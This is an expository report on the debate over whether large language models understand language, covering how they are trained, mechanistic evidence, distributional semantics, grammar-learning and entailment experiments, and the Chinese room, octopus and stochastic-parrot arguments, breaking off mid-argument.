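# Whether large language models understand: statistical competence, rule-governed reasoning and truth

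## What the question asks, and how a language model is made

A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They hold conversations, translate, write software and solve problems in mathematics, although nobody wrote the rules of grammar or the facts of geography into them. Since about 2020, when the first widely known large language model (GPT-3) appeared, researchers have argued over whether such systems understand language or only reproduce patterns in the writing of people who do.

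*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) recalls that, before fluent language models appeared, the field generally agreed that AI systems such as translation programs did their jobs without understanding the text they processed. Fluent models divided the field. One camp held that they understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level, and pointed to their scores on tests of language understanding, which sometimes exceeded people's. The other camp held that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning because they have no experience of the world. On this view, a model can connect the word "tickle" only to other words, whereas people know what a tickle is because they have bodies. This camp attributed the impression of understanding to the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is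 people's tendency to credit a machine with understanding at the slightest hint of humanlike speech.

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these systems, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed; respondents had on average predicted 49%. For models that also learn from images or other sensors, agreement rose to 67%. Mitchell and Krakauer report the 51% as the view of 480 people, which is the number who completed the survey. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who had done so. Agreement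 was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily over-represented, so a more representative sample might have split less evenly.

No later survey repeats the question. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, found that 29% of 303 researchers from several fields regarded current systems as "intelligent". Their survey asked about intelligence rather than understanding, and about existing systems rather than possible ones. In July 2026, Li, Teng and colleagues, in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, still described the debate between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching" as an impasse.

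Part of the trouble is the word "understand". Michael and colleagues left it undefined on purpose and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should, so two people who agreed on every fact about a model could have given opposite answers.

### What people mean by understanding

One thing people mean by understanding is knowing how to use words correctly. Someone who understands the sentence "Faulty wiring caused the fire" in this sense knows that wiring can be old or loose but not sarcastic, and that "an electrical fault started the blaze" reports the same event.

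Another is reference. The speaker's word "wiring" refers to actual wires in a wall, and whatever makes that connection is usually called grounding. Sceptics about language models often have reference in mind. John Searle's Chinese room and the phrase "stochastic parrot" both concern it, and *Language writ large* holds that models completely lack the sensory and bodily capacity that people use to connect words to things.

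Understanding can also mean grasping how facts are connected. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses the example of a house fire to distinguish this from knowledge. A child who hears from an adult that faulty wiring caused the fire knows the cause, but she may be unable to explain how faulty wiring starts a fire.

Finally, people draw conclusions for reasons. A person who is told that the house next door has the same wiring concludes that it is also at risk. She draws this conclusion because the facts support it, not because warnings tend to follow reports of fires.

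The child's case shows that a person can have some of these abilities without others. An argument that a model lacks one of them therefore does not settle whether it has the rest. Even if the tickle example succeeds, a model might still be able to follow a proof. Whether a model has conscious experience is a further question. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experienced understanding of a human being.

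### How a model is trained

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A token need not mean anything on its own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

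Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the most probable next token after "To be or not to" might be "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

Training compares this forecast with the token that the text really contains. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Averaged over N tokens, it is

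L = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A network that gave the actual token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, the network minimizes its average loss by predicting those probabilities rather than assigning all the probability to the more common continuation. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, in small steps that reduce the loss. It repeats this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The loss defines what counts as success but does not specify how the network should achieve it.

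Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which is built around attention. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vector for "bat" might carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding text. The network computes a query from the current token, roughly specifying what information would be useful there. It also computes a key and a value from each available token. The key labels the information that token can supply, and the value contains it. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The network then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's vector. If "baseball" came earlier, "bat" may lose its animal features. Each layer runs many of these operations, called attention heads,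 in parallel, and some specialise, for instance in linking a pronoun to its noun. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

To produce text, the system picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Lin stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it. Always picking the most probable token gives predictable text, while sampling gives more varied text, so a single answer is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

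This first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Engineers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, first on examples of requests with good answers and then on human judgements of which answers are better. To make a reasoning model, they also train it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, often by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lin points out that post-training on examples and preferences changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model does not go on learning from its conversations.

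### What follows from the training task, and what does not

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises the model for functions beyond next-token prediction. It also mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but that does not explain how an eye works. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Engineers know a language model's machinery completely and set its training objective themselves, but they do not know in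 advance what procedure will end up in the weights.

This removes a bad reason for denying that models understand, but it gives no reason to think they do. Sceptics have a better argument than the slogan, although the crude version of it fails. In that version, models recite their training text, rather like Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up every possible exchange in a giant table. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

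As Millière and Buckner present the position, more sophisticated sceptics say that language models interpolate. The models largely succeed on cases similar to those in their training data, but are unreliable when they have to extrapolate to cases for which the data gives little or no support. Two kinds of evidence support this view. Success is often brittle, so a superficial change in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. Researchers can also often trace an impressive ability back to the training text after the fact. Plausible chess moves, for example, are less surprising from a model trained on thousands of game records. When a model is trained on much of what people have written, its training data includes something close to most ordinary questions, so its success on them doesn't show whether it can do more than interpolate.

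The weak point of the position is the word "similar". Without a measure of similarity fixed beforehand, the sceptic can call any success interpolation after the fact. Experimenters can avoid this by controlling what the model is trained on. In work that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs still made the two agree when many words separated them. The result concerns only one part of grammar, but it is extrapolation in a sense that the experimenters specified in advance, and experiments like it can test the sceptic's claim one ability at a time.

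Such experiments depend on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, success on a given test. Performance can overstate competence. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument says that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose citizenship for life. The model must choose between "grand theft auto is a felony" and "grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model, scored almost as well as humans. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the data so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

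Performance can also understate competence. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a psychological test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so forms a false belief about its contents. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often missed that the person could now see the popcorn. Later work found that many such errors disappeared once the text spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that the models had lacked knowledge about transparent bags rather than the ability to track beliefs.

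### Rules and associations

Much of the dispute is about how a model arrives at an answer, and this report distinguishes two ways. Rule-governed computation is a procedure that works the same way whatever its inputs are about. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls it non-content-specific. The standard example is modus ponens, which derives Q from "if P, then Q" and "P". It works equally well whether the sentences are about rain and wet streets or contain invented words, as in "If the glorp is red, the dax is heavy; the glorp is red; so the dax is heavy." A content-specific association is a learned link from one particular input to one particular output. Anyone who has heard the proverb can complete "A stitch in time saves" with "nine", but that link doesn't help with "A stitch in winter saves".

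The distinction applies to the process, and a single output rarely reveals which process produced it. A reasoner who applies modus ponens would complete "If it rains, the street gets wet. It is raining. So the street" with "gets wet", but so would a network trained on text that often mentions rain and wet streets together. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the logical form constant and change the content, or look inside the network.

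### Understanding as a matter of degree

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take the second route in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They assume that understanding something means seeing connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a network connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The network forms a feature, a direction in the space of its internal activations, that responds to an entity or property however a text describes it. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different phrasings, several languages and photographs. The feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

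A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts that happen to be true. These links can be static, such as the one between Marie Curie and being a physicist, or dynamic, as when a network trained on the moves of a board game keeps an up-to-date record of the board.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. The evidence for it is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a reusable computation. For example, a small network trained on sums that wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, first memorised its examples and later learned a compact procedure that also solved sums it had never seen.

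This scale measures how far a system unifies what it has learned, and other scales rank the same system differently. Wei grades understanding by how demanding an explanation a person can give, from minimal to everyday to scientific to an ideal limit. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around has a modest degree of understanding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* grades understanding by grounding. It classes the understanding of models that add images or other senses to text as shallow, and defines deep understanding as humanlike. A text-only model could reach Beckmann and Queloz's top tier on some task and still have no understanding on the grounding scale. Experiments on the model's circuits would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about which connections matter for understanding.

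Beckmann and Queloz attach two limits to their claim. First, the principled understanding they find is "crystallized", meaning that training fixed the procedure in the weights. Whether models can also discover a new principle on the spot, which would be "fluid" understanding, is a separate question. The second limit is more serious for anyone who wants a verdict on whole models. The tiers describe mechanisms, and a single model contains a "motley mix" of them, from rote memory through crude shortcuts to general procedures, all running in parallel. For example, researchers have identified a circuit that correctly processes the form of a logical argument. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the sentences sound plausible, can override it, so a model may have a rule and still give the answer that an association favours.

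## How word meaning can be learned from which words occur together

A text-only model learns about the word "coffee" only from sentences in which people used it. Decades before such models existed, linguists had an account of why this might be enough to learn part of a word's meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces this account to Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. J. R. Firth made a similar argument in 1957. Suppose someone reads that a waiter brought a pot of marsk, that marsk keeps people awake and that some people take it with milk. She will guess that marsk is a drink like coffee, although she has never seen or tasted any.

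### From counts to word vectors

Researchers turned this idea into numbers by counting. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Here w is a word, c is a word from its context, and P(w, c) is the share of text windows, stretches of perhaps ten words, that contain both. Suppose that "coffee" occurs in 200 of 10,000 windows, "cup" in 100 and both together in 40. If the words occurred independently, they would be expected to share only 2 windows (0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000). They share 20 times as many, so their PMI is log₂(20), or about 4.3. PMI also discounts words that are common everywhere. If "the" occurs in 5,000 windows and shares 100 of them with "coffee", it shares more than "cup" does, but 100 is exactly the number expected by chance, so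 the PMI is 0.

A word's scores with every context word form a long row of numbers. "Coffee" might score 4.3 with "cup", 5 with "brew" and 0 with "fuse". "Tea" might score 4.1, 5.2 and 0 with the same three words, and "wiring" 0, 0 and 6. If each row is treated as a direction in space, "coffee" and "tea" point almost the same way, while "wiring" is at right angles to both. This can happen even if "coffee" and "tea" never appear in the same window, because they occur with the same context words.

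Word2vec, a small neural network from 2013, produces much shorter vectors without explicitly building such a table. It learns to tell real pairs of a word and a nearby context word from random pairs. Training makes the dot product of a pair's two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) high for real pairs and low for random ones. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that this amounts to compressing a table of PMI scores. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), they showed that the dot product for each pair approaches its PMI minus log k, where k is the number of random pairs for each real one.

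The coffee example shows why. "Coffee" and "cup" occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts. If the network is trained on five random pairs for every real one, this pair will appear as a real pair 20 times for every 5 times it appears as a random one. The odds that it is real are therefore 4 to 1, and the dot product the network should learn is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. This equals the PMI in natural logarithms (3.0) minus the logarithm of 5 (1.6).

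The original proof assumes vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. Real word vectors have a few hundred entries, so they can only approximate the table, and words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (2018) describes how to compute the same kind of vector directly, by counting the pairs, computing the PMI, subtracting log k, replacing negative scores with zero and compressing the table with a standard method from linear algebra. According to *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018), GloVe, word2vec's best-known rival, also compresses a table, one containing the logarithms of the counts. Word vectors learned in these ways summarize co-occurrence statistics, and their defects follow from that.

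One defect of this method is that it gives opposites similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "coffee", "water", "weather" and "too", so their vectors reflect that they fit the same places in a sentence but capture the difference in meaning poorly. Another defect is that each word gets only one vector, however many senses it has. The vector for "play" mixes uses of the word about playgrounds with uses about theatres.

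A third problem is that writers often leave out what readers already know. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers try to be informative and to say no more than they need to. People therefore seldom write that sheep are white, but they do mention black ones. As a result, counting how often words occur together can link "sheep" to "black" more strongly than to "white", although most sheep are white. More text of the same kind would not help, because its writers would leave out the same things.

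### Grammar, and Chomsky's objection

Traditional statistical language models, called n-gram models, estimated the probability of the next word from how often it had followed the last few words. Schüle explains that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table for ten-word sequences would need up to 10⁵⁰ entries, so in practice these models used a context of about three words. Neural networks replace the table with vectors, which are similar for related words. Learning from "the cat sat on the mat" therefore also raises the probability of "the dog lay on the rug", which the network may never have seen. In a transformer, attention also adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "play" can have a different vector for each of its senses. The wider context can also separate opposites such as "hot" and "cold", since people reheat coffee that has gone cold and blow on coffee that is too hot.

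Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics could not capture even the grammar of a language. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is ungrammatical. Nobody had ever used either sentence, so a statistical model might rate them as equally remote from English. The objection works against a model that only counts strings of words. Whether it also works against a network that generalises from similar words and structures is an empirical question, which researchers have tested most thoroughly on subject-verb agreement.

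The standard test of subject-verb agreement, which Tal Linzen and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The subject is "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", which would take "is". *Universal Transformers* (2018) gives an example with a singular subject and a plural noun next to the verb, "The number of men is not clear". A model that has only learned to match the verb to the last noun will fail on both. Millière and Buckner report that modern language models pass such tests across a wide range of grammatical constructions. They also cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model got worse at agreement, which shows that it had been using that information.

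Passing the test does not show where the ability came from, since a large model's training text contains many sentences with misleading nouns. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, ruled out that source by training small transformers, of about 18 million weights, from scratch on artificial sentences. Other words could come between a subject and its verb in these sentences, although Millière and Buckner cite the experiment as one in which the two were always adjacent. Every training sentence fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun, so the training set favoured neither. In "my zebra by the yak swims", for example, the verb agrees with both "zebra", its subject, and "yak", the nearest noun. The test was whether, after "my zebra by the yaks", the model gave a higher probability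 to "swims", which follows the subject rule, or "swim", which follows the nearest-noun rule.

The experiment covered four more tasks of the same design. In one, the model turns a statement into a question. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" whether the rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", because moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" A model that had learned this linear rule would score 0% on the test sentences, and one that had learned the rule based on sentence structure would score 100%. Models trained to predict every next token averaged about 75% on this task over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. These models did well on all five tasks, but models with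 other training objectives did not, including those trained only to produce the output sentence from the input sentence. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) studied this last kind of model, which explains why it had come to the opposite conclusion.

So the preference for structure came largely from the training task. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this is because a next-token model has to predict every word. Moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule for predicting the auxiliary alone, but a grammar built from phrases can describe a noun phrase once and use it wherever noun phrases occur, which makes it the simpler account of the whole text. They checked this by comparing two kinds of grammar on simplicity and fit to the data. The models generally followed sentence structure where the phrase-based grammar scored better, and failed to do so in a case where the other grammar scored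 better. This is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, but it includes a predicted failure, which makes it more convincing than an explanation fitted only to successes.

Ahuja and colleagues found that a model can contain both rules at once. Partway through training, they took a network that scored 30% on the test questions and switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. One selection left a subnetwork that scored 100%, and another left one that scored 0%, the score the linear rule predicts. They could find both kinds of subnetwork until the end of training, even as the whole model increasingly behaved as if it followed sentence structure. When they added 10,000 examples that only the structural rule could explain, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the linear rule. A model may therefore keep a shortcut alongside a rule when its training text is consistent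 with both.

These results refute the claim that grammar cannot in principle be learned from statistics. Chomsky also argued that children form questions correctly although they hear few sentences that would rule out the linear rule. From this he and others concluded that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Large models do not test that conclusion directly, as Millière and Buckner point out, because they are trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. The small models come closer to doing so, but their training set helped them by including sentences like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, to be copied rather than turned into questions.

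### Meaning as a role in inference

A model could get every verb right without understanding the sentences, as Chomsky's example of grammatical nonsense suggests. Defenders of language models often turn to conceptual role semantics to get from grammar to meaning. On this theory, a concept's meaning comes from its connections with other concepts, especially the inferences that involve it. For example, part of understanding "bachelor" is concluding from "he is a bachelor" that he is unmarried.

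Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used the theory in 2022 to argue that language models do learn meanings. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they don't clearly refer to anything in the world, so their meaning must come from their place in a web of related concepts. People use that web whenever they write, so text provides rich evidence about it. A model that learned the web from text would have learned the meanings, or at least the part of them that consists of relations between concepts.

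The argument supports partial understanding better than it supports complete understanding. "Perpetual motion machine" shows that a phrase can be meaningful without referring to anything, but not that reference contributes nothing to the meaning of "coffee". A critic can also say that the phrase gets its meaning from parts that do apply to things in the world, such as "motion" and "machine".

Ned Block, who developed the theory in the 1980s, questioned whether a conceptual role is itself the content of a concept or only helps to fix that content. The theory also faces the well-known problem of holism. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then learning one new fact about coffee changes the meaning of "coffee" and of everything connected with it, and no two people ever mean quite the same thing. Holism is less damaging to a claim of partial understanding, because one can say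 that two speakers, or a speaker and a model, have similar concepts to the extent that their webs of connections are similar, which is how word vectors represent meaning.

Another difficulty, more specific to language models, is that inference and next-token prediction have different standards of correctness. Someone who says that she has two cats and then denies having a cat has made a mistake, however many people talk that way. Next-token prediction is judged against what writers actually wrote, so if writers often made this mistake, training would reward a model for reproducing it. Even a model that perfectly grasped which sentences come after which in text might therefore not grasp which sentences imply which. Mathematics can help answer whether the two can ever coincide.

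### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions, entailment can be inferred from the probabilities of texts.

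They begin with an unrealistic speaker who picks sentences at random from those he believes. Suppose he has just said that John has at least two cats. In every situation where he could have said this, "John has at least one cat" is also true, so he is just as likely to say it next as to repeat himself. The reverse does not hold. After "John has at least one cat", he can always repeat the sentence, but he can say "at least two" only if John has more than one. For this speaker, then, x entails y exactly when

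p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. Anyone who knew all the probabilities could read off the entailments without knowing what a cat is.

Real speakers want to tell people something, and to do it briefly. The main theorem therefore uses what Merrill and his co-authors call a Gricean speaker, who becomes more likely to say a sentence the more new information it gives the listener and less likely the more effort it costs. After "I have two cats", this speaker may well add "One is orange" but will hardly add "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. The condition for entailment becomes

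p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the probability of going on to say y with the probability of stopping. On the right, the speaker has just said y, so saying it again would add nothing. If the left side has the same value, y adds nothing after x either, which is what it means for x to entail y.

This partly answers the worry about correctness, because it shows that a fact about inference can be equivalent to a fact about frequencies. But it depends on strong assumptions. The model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly. The speakers must say only what they believe and never repeat what the listener already knows, and the listener must take in everything at once. The authors later issued a correction noting that the condition can also hold when y very nearly contradicts x.

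The amount of text needed is another obstacle. Merrill and colleagues calculated that estimating the probabilities by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also requires the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. Since such repetition is rare in ordinary text, a model can have a low average loss and still estimate its probability badly. In a simulation with three possible situations and seven utterances, even a simple three-word model separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time would do so with natural language.

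In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the probabilities of models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 show when one sentence entails another, using large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The probabilities distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, and better language models did so more clearly. On the broad collections, however, the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than other continuations. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that speakers avoid entailed sentences.

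People repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers, who always avoid redundancy. The researchers found that at least 2 in every 1,000 sentences on Wikipedia, and almost 19 in 1,000 in a collection of news articles, follow logically from the five sentences before them. They estimate that a Gricean speaker would produce about 1 in 100,000. Of the examples they examined, 44% repeated something for emphasis or clarity and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer's statement that the oysters were disappointing after a long description of how watery they were.

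The reversal makes the result harder to interpret. An entailed sentence usually shares many words with the sentence that entails it, and a model might raise its probability for that reason alone. The original prediction would have been better evidence, because shared words would push the probability the other way. That prediction did hold for sentences that depend on "and" and "or", and largely for sentences about numbers. Such cases are informative because word overlap barely differs between them. For example, "Ann had soup" adds information after "Ann had soup or salad" but not after "Ann had soup and salad", though the two openings differ in a single word. Still, a test whose direction changes with the type of sentence is a poor test. The 2024 results support the modest claim that models capture something about how the meanings of sentences are related, but they do not show that a model's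 probabilities contain a general procedure for determining whether one sentence entails another.

### Titus's argument

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and say that they concern only statistics. Lisa Titus argued in 2024, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to genuinely semantic ones. This is a strong argument, because people write "cup" near "coffee" because of what the words mean and what coffee comes in, whereas the model does so because of the pattern in people's writing. If the same pattern had arisen in some other way, training would have produced the same model. Meaning therefore seems to explain the writers' behaviour but not the model's.

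This argument does not repeat the redescription fallacy, because Titus's claim is about what best explains the finished model's behaviour and so has to be judged by what is known about finished models.

If "statistical properties" covers only which words occur near which, such properties cannot explain the results of the grammar experiments. In the training sentences about zebras and yaks, the verb always agreed with both its subject and the nearest noun, so those associations cannot explain why the models followed the subject when the two nouns differed in number. The explanation has to include the structure that the network had learned to track. If the term instead covers any regularity in text, however abstract, it includes the patterns that entailment produces, so a statistical explanation does not exclude a semantic one. Where the 2022 theorem applies, a system that responds to the right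 ratio of probabilities is thereby responding to entailment.

Titus's defenders could reply that the theorem holds only if writers avoid redundancy. When writers turned out to be redundant, the models' probabilities matched what writers did rather than what the theory predicted, as one would expect of a system that tracks usage. But this result cannot decide the matter, because someone who understood entailment perfectly and had to predict what people will write next would also expect them to state their conclusions. Testing whether a model can tell entailment from usage requires asking it to judge an argument, preferably one whose conclusion people would not ordinarily write.

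Titus's argument is stronger where meaning involves the world. Millière and Buckner hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. A model's record of whether the subject is singular or plural meets both conditions, since researchers can read it with a probe, and erasing it disrupts agreement. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong, which requires it to have the function of tracking the thing it represents. Training to predict text can supply that function for grammatical number, because a model that gets the number wrong predicts the wrong verb. But grammatical number is a feature of language, and it is less clear that prediction gives any internal state the function of tracking coffee rather than the word "coffee" and its neighbours. Block's version of conceptual role semantics raises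 the same problem, because he required a concept's role to include perception and action, and a model that only reads and writes text has no obvious counterpart to either. Titus's argument therefore does not refute the claim that models grasp relations between meanings, but the older doubt about grounding remains.

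## Whether words learned only from text refer to things in the world

A customer who says "My coffee is cold" is talking about the liquid in her cup. A language model can produce the same sentence, but sceptics deny that its word "coffee" refers to anything. People often confuse the sceptics' best-known arguments with one another, but the arguments rest on different premises and would prove different things if sound.

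### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the view he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers conclude, without being told, that he did not eat the hamburger, and the program could also answer questions like whether he ate it.

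Searle imagined himself in a locked room, doing the program's work on stories in Chinese, a language he does not know. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, which include a story and questions about it. Rules in English tell him which characters to pass back, and they identify the characters only by shape. With practice he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The argument runs:

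1. A program consists entirely of operations on symbols identified by their shape.
2. A person could carry out any such program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle meant his Chinese room argument to cover every computer simulation of the mind. If it applies to any program, it applies to language models, since a person could in principle calculate a transformer's output by hand. The model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, but that would not help the man in the room understand Chinese.

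Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers could think too. He also put no limit on what programs can do. The argument stipulates that the man's answers are perfect, so no test score could refute it. In one respect, though, the conclusion is broader than most sceptics about language models need. If some of the symbols came from a robot's camera and others moved its arms, the man inside would still only be matching shapes. So if Searle is right, connecting a program to cameras and limbs adds nothing to its understanding.

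A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. But this assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which is what the reply denies. Searle also objected that if the reply were right, even his stomach might count as understanding something, since one can describe digestion as information processing. But a stomach cannot answer questions about restaurants, as the system can, and the original dispute is about whether that ability shows understanding.

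Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that "this system only processes form" does not imply "this system has no grasp of meaning" without a further premise. Paul and Patricia Churchland supplied the premise in 1990 that syntax, the arrangement of symbols, neither constitutes meaning nor is sufficient for it. Søgaard regards this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The Chinese room thought experiment illustrates the premise but does not establish it.

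### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 with the example of someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Looking up one unknown word leads only to other unknown words. A person who already speaks a language might decipher the Chinese, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because she knows what people tend to write about. Someone learning a first language this way would have nowhere to start. Millière and Buckner compare a text-only model, which receives only symbols and the relations between them, to this first-language learner. If those relations cannot determine what any symbol refers to, the model cannot learn it from text.

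If sound, the dictionary argument would prove less than the Chinese room argument, because it applies only to systems that learn from symbols alone. Harnad proposed a remedy of the following kind. A robot that learned to apply "horse" and "stripes" to what its camera detects could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Many current assistants learn from images as well as text, so the dictionary argument does not rule out that their words refer to things in the world.

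Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

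Bender and Koller start from the premises that meaning is a relation between the forms of language and what speakers use them to communicate, and that a learner who encounters only the forms cannot work out what they are used to communicate. They predicted that such a learner would fail when a situation was new enough. In their example, an octopus that has learned language only by overhearing messages between two people, A and B, cannot help when A asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. The prediction now looks wrong, since today's assistants can give sensible advice about this. One could reply that many people have written about bears, whereas A and B never had. But that would mean the octopus fails because it has overheard too little text, rather than because text is all it has overheard.

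Bender and Koller also concluded that a good answer from the octopus would have only the meaning that A read into it. Nothing the octopus did could refute this conclusion, so it depends entirely on the premise about what meaning is.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Many people take the phrase as an accusation of rote repetition, but Millière and Buckner point out that its core concern is meaning. According to Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, the accusation is that models produce text that resembles meaningful speech without understanding, reference or any intention to communicate. Leighton sets out the part about intention as an argument:

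1. Competence in a language requires communicative intentions.
2. Language models have no communicative intentions.
3. Therefore, they are not competent in a language.

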